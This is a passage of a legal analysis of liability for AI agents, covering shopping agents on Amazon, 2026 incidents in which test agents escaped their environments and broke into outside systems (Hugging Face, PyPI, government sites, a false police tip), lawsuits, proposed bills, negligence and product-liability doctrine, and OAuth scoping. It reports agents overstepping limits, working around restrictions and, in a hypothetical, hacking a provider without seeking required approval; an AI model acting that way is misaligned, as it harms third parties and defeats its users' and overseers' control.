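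Contract law has one advantage for Amazon, because a claim does not depend on who accesses the site. A customer who promises not to use an unauthorized agent breaks that promise by using one, wherever the agent runs. Amazon would have difficulty proving that a single purchase cost it anything, so a lawsuit against an individual shopper seems unlikely. It could more easily close the customer's account, which may be a serious penalty for a small business that buys its supplies there. Amazon might also argue that an agent's supplier induces customers to break their contracts, which is a separate tort claim that the panel left open.

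Customers face more legal risk once they meet a technical block. A customer who sees the pop-up and changes the agent's settings to get past it looks more like someone going through a closed gate than someone breaking a term that hardly anyone reads. Amazon would have to show that it had refused the customer's access through an agent and not merely objected to the agent, which is uncertain under *Van Buren*. If Amazon closed the account and the customer returned under a relative's login, the second *Nosal* ruling would give Amazon a much stronger CFAA claim.

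Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. If every website can set legally binding conditions on the software its visitors use, people who don't check their permission before each visit could incur serious liability without noticing. But Amazon stated clearly that it did not want these agents, and server owners need some legal power to refuse hostile traffic. He expects owners to claim more power than they need.

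### Dividing the decision between user and platform

Amazon's spokesperson compared the agent Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and said such services should operate openly and respect a business's choice not to participate. The comparison is good for an agent that hides what it is but weaker for one that uses a customer's existing account, since a restaurant does not usually care whether the diner or an assistant phones in the order.

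Congress could settle the matter by statute. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would divide the decision between the user and the platform. Any such law has to specify which decisions belong to each, and the facts of the Amazon dispute suggest where that would be difficult.

One possible rule is a presumption of authorization: an agent may do on a website whatever its user may do there, unless the owner has a good reason to refuse. Users would then not have to read every site's terms before sending an agent there. The owner could still require the agent to identify itself, and could refuse one that overloads its servers or mishandles passwords. It is harder to decide whether lost advertising revenue is a good reason. If it is, Amazon can exclude almost any shopping agent, but if it is not, websites would have to serve visitors who may bring them much less income.

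The presumption should also cover only what the user is permitted to do. A customer may place orders through their own Amazon account, so an agent could too. An agent that inherits the bookkeeper's rights could download the client's invoices, but it would have no right to switch off the backups, because the bookkeeper has none.

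## Agents that entered outside systems on no one's orders, from July 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into computers that nobody had asked them to enter, whereas Amazon's customers had wanted an agent to visit Amazon. The bookkeeper's agent also entered an account unasked when it logged in to a client's cloud account, but the client had supplied that password. None of the owners in the new cases had consented, so the legal argument has mostly been about whether any person had the state of mind that hacking laws require.

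### What the agents entered and changed

Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests when they left their test environments and reached real systems on the internet. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which draws on a complaint against OpenAI, reports that about 700 agents were involved. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

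OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, about ten days after it happened. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups allege that OpenAI took days to discover the attack.

In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The bureau and the commission both publish a lot of data for public use, so some of that access may have been lawful. Bot Mutiny reports that another OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the Australian government found out from an email. The four nonprofits also list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

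Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement and on July 30 disclosed three break-ins, the earliest from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes them:

| Model | What it entered or changed | Whose system it was |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a website | An organization with the same name as the fictional company in the test |
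| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software; the package ran on 15 systems and took login details from one | PyPI and the owners of the 15 systems, including a security company |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an online application | A company with no connection to the test |

Anthropic contacted all three organizations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

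Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. The four do not include an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved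 murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The false tip is the closest of these incidents to an ordinary side effect. The police site invited tips from the public, so the agent probably needed no further permission to use it, and the problem was the content of the tip. In the Ryanair case, the judge held that adding inaccurate data can impair a database's integrity, so a false tip could count as damage under the CFAA. But the damage offense would require someone to have intended the damage. The four nonprofits also allege that an agent bypassed a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data. That looks more like unauthorized access, since a paywall is a technical gate of the kind *Van Buren* recognized.

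### The missing intent

Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a person who did by hand what the agents did at Hugging Face would almost certainly face CFAA charges. But the offenses that might apply require a person to have intentionally accessed a computer or intentionally caused damage, and nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's servers. The agents can't meet the intent requirement themselves if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit in treating an agent as a tool. OpenAI ran these agents itself, so it could not easily use Perplexity's argument that only a customer had accessed the other side's computers, and it would have to rely on the lack of intent.

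Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. The department's instructions support his view, because they require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. If OpenAI took days to discover the attack, as the nonprofits allege, then probably nobody there knew those facts while the attack was going on.

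Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested that senators take any of the long reports on OpenAI's incidents and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

Imagining a human employee in the agent's place works well for everything except intent. The agents entered private systems and took data without permission. Bot Mutiny quotes a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". An employee who wrote that could hardly claim a misunderstanding, and a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. But imagining an employee also adds a human mind, which the prosecution's case lacks. Ohm seems to accept this. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’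 AI agents* (2026), he told the hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws. He urged Congress to make AI developers liable without proof of fault, a standard known as strict liability.

Ohm's test is also less damning for Anthropic, because its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. An employee told the same by an employer could honestly claim not to know that the systems were real, at least until the evidence became hard to ignore. The internal research model stopped after recognizing that the cloud account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a less charitable preliminary view, that the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and that they were reckless in pursuing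 a narrow goal. Legally, though, calling a model reckless does not establish whether anyone at the company consciously ignored a risk.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that these break-ins have happened several times, so only the company responsible for the first one could say it did not know its agents might behave this way.

This argument has force for future cases but is weaker for those already disclosed. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and the Medicare case from June, before any company had announced anything, so what each company's staff had already seen matters for those months. Repetition also proves less than Kajunju suggests. A developer that has seen several break-ins knows that another is possible, perhaps likely. But the Model Penal Code's test of knowledge requires practical certainty, and the developer is not practically certain that its agent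 will enter a particular company's servers on a particular day. Going ahead with the same kind of test anyway looks like recklessness. The CFAA punishes recklessness only after an intentional unauthorized access, so recklessness alone would not be enough for a conviction.

Federal officials have shown little interest in testing these limits. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel wanted to pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. In those statements, neither official described a company whose agents acted in ways it had not expected.

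### A nonprofit sues OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing that access, by taking or using data from them, and by introducing a "computer contaminant". CNBC thought this was the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

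Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. Only the owner or lessee of an affected system or data can bring a civil action under the CDAFA itself, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

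A private plaintiff under that law must still show that it was injured itself. LASST says its staff took dozens of hours away from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. The Supreme Court of California accepted this type of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where an organization had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. OpenAI could reply that giving three briefings about an AI accident is normal work for an AI safety group.

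LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, or causing such access, directly or through AI agents. The word "knowingly" could weaken the order. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and nobody at OpenAI knew, OpenAI could argue that it had not disobeyed.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the Hugging Face incident serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December 2026.

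### Section 1714.46 and the element of knowledge

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. AB 316 created this section, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

This probably doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because knowledge is part of what the plaintiff has to prove, not a defense that the defendant raises. If OpenAI offered no evidence at all, it would not have used the forbidden defense, but LASST would still lose its CDAFA claim if it had no evidence that somebody knew.

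Section 1714.46 is more useful for deciding who acted. Without it, OpenAI could argue that the agents chose Hugging Face by themselves, so the company neither accessed the servers nor caused the access. A court applying the section should reject that argument. The section would also help the bookkeeper's client, because the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the folder on its own. The client would still have to prove that the firm acted "knowingly".

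LASST could respond that denying knowledge sometimes amounts to the forbidden defense. If OpenAI argues only that its staff did not know because the agents acted alone, it is arguably blaming the agents' autonomy. But accepting this argument would make developers liable under a statute about knowing conduct even when no person knew what the agents were doing. A legislature that wanted such a large change would probably have said so more directly.

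The phrase "harm to the plaintiff" may also be a problem for LASST. The agents harmed Hugging Face, and LASST's harm consists of the hours it spent talking about the incident. OpenAI could argue that the section protects the owner of the invaded system but not a group that reacted to the news.

So LASST needs evidence of knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes its two theories. One is that the agents themselves knowingly entered without permission. METR's findings about the agents' reasoning support this theory, but a court would have to treat a program's output as a company's knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool weighs against doing so, although it does not bind a state court on California law.

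The other theory is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". Courts generally find willful blindness when people strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. LASST points out that OpenAI ran its tests without the classifiers that normally stop a model from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. By itself, this is weak evidence, because Anthropic also tests models without such safeguards to measure what they can do.

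The dates are more damaging to OpenAI. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents began their attack on Hugging Face on July 10. If OpenAI's staff already knew that agents had gone beyond their limits, resuming the tests after two days may well have been reckless. Showing willful blindness would require more evidence, such as messages showing that staff suspected the agents were entering other companies' systems and chose not to investigate.

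LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair because they made others bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. A court could accept that argument without finding a knowing violation of the CDAFA. Such a ruling would do little to clarify hacking law, but it might still lead to an order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests.

### California's own lawsuit

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the company in the same court. He accused it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

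Bonta's claims avoid some of LASST's difficulties. As attorney general, he can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost staff time. He also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. That claim concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so the state may not have to prove that anyone knew about a particular break-in.

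The state has gathered evidence that LASST did not have. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. When an incident is not disclosed, system owners may never learn that an agent entered their computers. The undisclosed incidents also support Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on the company's statements rather than on what its agents did.

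The state asks for court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, which is very little for a company of this size. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Still, OpenAI probably has the most reason to fear the court-ordered changes.

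OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Similar accidents at other laboratories are a weak defense, although they may help OpenAI argue that it met its industry's standards.

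The four nonprofits had filed their own suit on November 12, with Whitmer among their lawyers. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies, again under the Unfair Competition Law. None of the plaintiffs in these three suits owns a system that an agent entered.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would amend the CFAA so that the operators and developers of AI agents could face both prosecution and civil suits over hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would treat the two groups differently:

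- An operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could take action against both.

The standard for operators is unclear because it combines knowledge and recklessness. According to Roll Call, Hawley had described the bill more simply before the announcement, as making users liable for reckless deployment. The difference would matter to the bookkeeper who used the agent on the client's folder after watching it delete the wrong files twice that week. That could be reckless, but the bookkeeper did not know the agent would delete the client's records. It is also uncertain whether deleting files in a folder the client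 had shared would count as hacking.

The developer's standard would change the law more. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. A company that tests its models' hacking skills could hardly deny knowing about them, and skipping the tests would no longer let it plead ignorance, so companies would have one less reason to avoid testing. The dispute would then be over which safeguards are reasonable, and the companies' own reports since July describe many that they adopted only after the incidents.

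Hawley compares agents to other products and says a company that makes one recklessly should answer for the damage. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Imprisoning people for negligence would be a significant step, since federal criminal law rarely does so. Hawley's comparison assumes a reckless maker, and it would be easier to defend requiring recklessness for the criminal penalties and only negligence for the civil suits.

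There are other objections to the bill. Bailey's doubt about writing rules for one technology into the CFAA applies to it. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China. President Donald Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. AI executives signed a set of them at the White House the same week, and he called them "morally binding". Patel worries about punishing people who lawfully create a model that a criminal later alters. The bill's reference to reasonable safeguards might protect such a developer, but a company that publishes its model's weights cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. Ohm's strict liability proposal goes further than the bill, because a victim would not have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

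*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill. It does not appear to have advanced since. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

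## Liability for carelessness and for defective agents

A person can be negligent without intending harm or knowing that permission is missing, so negligence covers side effects that the computer misuse statutes leave out. The bookkeeper's client has a good negligence claim against the firm for the deleted folder. A claim against the agent's developer is harder to win, and strangers who lose only money may recover nothing. Some lawyers would therefore hold companies responsible for their agents without proof of carelessness.

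### Negligence and the deleted folder

To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable damage of a kind the law compensates.

The firm almost certainly owed its client a duty, because it had agreed to look after the client's books. Contracts for professional services usually include a promise of reasonable skill and care, so the client could probably sue for breach of contract too. The developer made the client no such promise, so the client would have to persuade a court that the developer should have had clients like this one in mind.

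The next issue is what a careful firm would have done. The fullest guide to English law on this is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement published in July 2026. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that professionals are likely to be negligent if they don't check that an AI system suits the task or don't oversee its outputs. The firm let an agent edit a client's records while the bookkeeper was at lunch, even though reports of agents deleting the wrong files were already common.

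The client must also show that the folder's records would have survived if the firm had been careful. This is easy if the firm failed to make a copy, since a copy would have preserved them whatever the agent did. It is harder if the firm gave a vague instruction, because agents sometimes fail to follow even clear ones.

The client's own carelessness can reduce the damages it recovers. If it had kept its only records in a folder that outsiders could edit, an English court might find contributory negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's description of contributory negligence as "never a complete defence".

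### When the loss is only money

In negligence cases, courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen cut a power cable and shut down an English factory. The owner recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 of lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from metal it could not melt while the power was off. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California likewise refused compensation to businesses that lost customers when a leak drove residents away. A single accident can cost a great many people money, and judges have struggled to find another way to limit liability.

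The main exception applies when the parties have a special relationship. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the Taskforce's January 2026 draft required one party to have assumed a responsibility to the other. The firm had assumed a responsibility to its client but not to the other people who used the client's portal, so they probably cannot recover for the time they lost when the agent slowed it down.

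The client would do better against the developer by arguing that the deletion damaged its property. American courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage, mostly in disputes over insurance. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a power failure that wiped computers' memory caused "physical damage". The Fourth Circuit held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither ruling decides a negligence claim.

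In England, the client would have the same problem as in trespass, because generally only the owner or possessor of damaged property can claim for the damage, and a hosting company may own the disk. In New York, the client has a better argument under *Thyroff* that the records themselves are property.

### The UK's legal statement

The Taskforce concluded that English law can deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain and negligence to govern most of the rest. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. According to Whittaker, the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

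Computer-use agents do not fit this scheme well. Anthropic and OpenAI make general-purpose models, but they also sell finished agents and advertise them for organizing files or reconciling invoices. A company that does this would have difficulty arguing that those uses were unforeseeable.

The Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable when an AI acts autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this passage in the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the agent's own choice breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. On that reading, the claimant still has to prove carelessness, although the passage alone could suggest something close to liability without fault. Where there is no fault, contract or special statute,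 whoever suffered the loss bears it.

Pinsent Masons infer that developers become more likely to be liable as their systems need less human input. But A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce also acknowledged that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless tort law develops. These claims can both be true, because a developer that sells an agent to work alone cannot easily blame the agent's independence, but the less predictable the agent is, the harder it is to say what precaution the developer should have taken.

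The Taskforce also suggested that an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to reduce risks. This could discourage helpful updates, though A&O Shearman reply that withholding them would increase the risk of harm and might itself be negligent.

Claimants may struggle to prove why an agent acted as it did. Courts can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, and experts could rerun the task with different safeguards. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that a claimant may sometimes need to show only that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage. That could help the client if the firm's poor supervision and the developer's poor testing combined to cause the deletion.

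### Alice's agent and the cloud provider

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, applies negligence law to a computer-use agent that disobeys its user. A company sells the agent as a personal assistant. Alice, a customer, tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, and to ask her before any high-impact action. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud provider that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the provider's servers. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers suffer identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognized the hack as a high-impact action but decided not to wait for Alice's approval, because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

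The working group that discussed the case included more than 20 lawyers, academics and industry representatives. They generally agreed that harm to the provider and its customers was foreseeable, but were less sure that anyone owed those victims a duty of care. Besides foreseeability, Singapore law requires proximity, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and courts are reluctant to recognize a duty to the whole world.

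To judge whether each party had been careful, the group looked at what it controlled:

- The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed remaining weaknesses.
- The supplier of the tool that clicked and typed was probably not at fault, since the tool worked as intended.
- The company selling the agent could have tested it and provided ways for users to supervise it.
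- Alice had to do only what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Watching the agent constantly might be too much to ask.

A better safeguard in Alice's instructions might have made no difference. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, which the group did not assume, the agent disregarded the one she gave it.

A defendant could also argue that hacking is too abnormal an escalation from running errands for the losses to be recoverable. However, generally only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. In the paper's example, a trading agent steals from other people's accounts, and its deployer may not foresee theft but should foresee financial loss. If "financial loss" counts as a type of harm, this argument covers a great many cases, since almost any mistake can cost somebody money. The bookkeeper's client can describe its loss more narrowly, as records deleted during a cleanup.

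IMDA reports that most of the group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, although claims would often be slow and expensive to prove. The group did not agree on who should pay if everybody took care and the agent still did something unexpected. It suggested studying record-keeping duties and legal presumptions that would help claimants, but made no specific policy recommendations.

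### Responsibility for an agent as if it were an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The bookkeeper's firm is therefore liable if the bookkeeper used the agent carelessly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents acting for their designers or users, which would make the firm liable for the agent's mistakes as well as the bookkeeper's.

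The Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for an AI's actions under English law, because such liability requires a tort by another legal person and an AI is not one. The American Restatement (Third) of Agency similarly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

A legislature could remove that obstacle, which would have some appeal. The firm profits from the agent and chooses its permissions, so perhaps it should be liable for the agent's errors as it is for a clerk's. To decide whether software had behaved carelessly, a court could ask whether a competent human would have done the same. A clerk would plainly be careless to switch off a client's backups with a password meant for downloading invoices. The comparison is less helpful for mistakes that no human would make, such as clicking the same button 27 times.

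English law already has a narrower alternative in the non-delegable duty, which some people owe and cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else. A hospital, for example, could be liable to a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step. But the examples reported from the Taskforce's statement concern patients and employees, and a client's bookkeeping records may well not qualify.

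### Yao's proposal to follow the agent's plan

Yao would apply the rules on employees and contractors without treating the agent as a legal person. If a user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, the agent resembles an independent contractor, whose methods are generally not the client's responsibility. The developer or deployer should usually be liable for harmful methods. If the agent abandons the user's goal, it resembles an employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job that ends the employer's vicarious liability. The developer should then be strictly liable for a defective design.

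To apply this, a court would examine the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or affecting a third party?

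The bookkeeper wanted a tidy drive and lower storage costs. Deleting the folder, switching off paid backups and searching the portal for duplicates all serve that goal, assuming the connection appears in the log. None would count as a frolic, even though the bookkeeper never expected the agent to enter the client's cloud account. Deleting the folder and switching off the backups were unauthorized ways of reaching an authorized goal, and the agent should have asked before doing either.

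Yao would require developers to build in such confirmations, periodic checks on the user's goals, clear signs of uncertainty and tamper-evident logs. A court could draw conclusions against a company that kept poor logs. This is sensible because the company that controls the evidence often has the most to lose from it.

The comparison with contractors is less convincing. Someone harmed by a human contractor can usually sue the contractor, but nobody can sue the agent, so Yao assigns liability to the developer or deployer. The old rule does not require this, though it may be good policy. The rule on frolics also does not make the company that supplied an employee's tools strictly liable. The confirmation prompts would also go to the bookkeeper, who cannot consent for the client.

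### Strict liability and *Rylands v. Fletcher*

The main argument for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, is that victims should not have to trace a fault through a model's training, the product built on it and the user's settings. A second argument, published in Noema, is that AI developers who took the standard precautions are rarely liable under American negligence law, even if their engineers knew those precautions might fail. This somewhat overstates the protection, because in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the Second Circuit held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, though most of their industry did without them. Still, a claimant has to identify a better precaution and prove it would have worked.

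Some members of the Singapore group feared that companies would avoid markets where they faced unlimited claims, and that users would become careless if somebody else always paid. They also objected that strict liability treats careful and careless developers alike. This objection is weak because a developer whose precautions work will have fewer accidents to pay for. The risk of unlimited claims is more serious for an agent that can act on thousands of systems. IMDA mentions compromises, including a cap on damages and strict liability only for high-risk uses.

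*Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) is an English precedent for liability without fault. A mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbor's mine, and he was liable although he had not known that the shafts connected to the mine. The rule covers a person who brings onto land something likely to cause harm if it escapes. UK Human Rights Blog compares the reservoir with the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped before attacking Hugging Face. A reason to adapt the rule to such cases is that the victim may be unable to discover what went wrong. But the blog considers this adaptation unlikely, because most reported incidents could support a negligence claim.

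*Rylands* would also be hard to apply here because courts now treat it as a branch of private nuisance, the tort that protects the use of land, and require the type of harm to have been foreseeable. A lost folder has little to do with the client's land, and the bookkeeper's agent did not escape from anywhere, since the client had shared the folder with the firm.

The American counterpart is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as unusual activities that remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards removed is much more likely to qualify than sorting files with an agent that millions of people use, which is a common activity.

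### Herbosch and defective products

Under American product liability law, whether liability is strict depends on the kind of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. To prove a design defect, a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to proving negligence.

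In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs adjustments rather than replacement. One proposed adjustment is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare victims from arguing about what a reasonable developer should have done.

The client would still have to show that the training data was inadequate and led to the deletion. The Singapore group doubted that anyone can say definitively how many examples a model needs to be properly trained. The agent may also have deleted the folder because the developer made it too willing to act on vague requests, which is a design problem. American product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, so the dispute over whether data is property would arise again.

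For causation, Herbosch looks to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have cured the patient. Some American courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose tests showed that a warning about shared folders prevents 40% of wrongful deletions, and the client lost $10,000 from such a deletion. The client would get nothing under the usual rule, because the warning would probably not have saved the folder, but would get $4,000 under the lost-chance approach. This method suits agents better than patients because engineers can run the same task hundreds of times with and without a safeguard.

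### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 settles two issues that remain difficult elsewhere. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it lets victims claim for the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of restoring it. The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so it does not cover agents already on sale by then. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover AI supplied purely as software.

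The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. UK Human Rights Blog calls this "qualified strict liability" because the test includes some considerations from negligence. A developer could argue, for instance, that nobody should expect an agent to interpret a vague request perfectly.

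Articles 9 and 10 make it easier for claimants to prove their case. Under Article 9, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would help claimants when the developer holds the only complete record of what its agent did.

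The directive's rules would not help the bookkeeper's client, because only individuals can claim and data used for professional purposes is excluded, even if the owner also uses it privately. The client's financial records are professional data, and so are its employees' payroll records. If the agent had deleted a person's family photographs, that person could claim for the loss, though probably not if they could restore the photographs from a backup for free. Purely financial loss is not enough for a claim, so the directive does not compensate people for a slow portal either.

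The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make other claims over harm from AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses whose records an agent destroys therefore still depend mainly on contract and national tort law.

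## Designing agents' permissions around what the law asks

A court deciding whether the bookkeeper's firm took reasonable care would ask what the firm could have done before it started the agent. Possible measures limit what an agent can reach, make its changes reversible or record what it did. Some also reduce the loss or help prove that a system owner gave permission. Several produce evidence of what the firm knew, which can help the other side.

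### Credentials that cover one task

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. People often break it when they set up agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving an agent one's own password as a common practice. Another shortcut is a long-lived API key, a string of characters that lets one program use another. Such a key typically gives access to a whole service, and anyone who gets a copy can use it.

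The main alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password. Suppose the client wants the firm's agent to download invoices from its cloud account. With OAuth, it would work like this:

1. The firm registers the agent's software with the cloud service, which gives the software its own identifier.
2. The software sends the client to the service's login page with a request for a particular scope, such as "read invoices".
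3. The client signs in on that page, sees which program is asking and for what, and approves or refuses.
4. The service sends a one-time code back to the software through the client's browser.
5. The software exchanges the code for an access token, a credential that carries the approved scope and usually expires within minutes or hours.
6. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the service refuses anything outside the scope, such as a change to the backup settings.

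The client can later cancel the agent's access without changing its password, although a token already in use may work until it expires.

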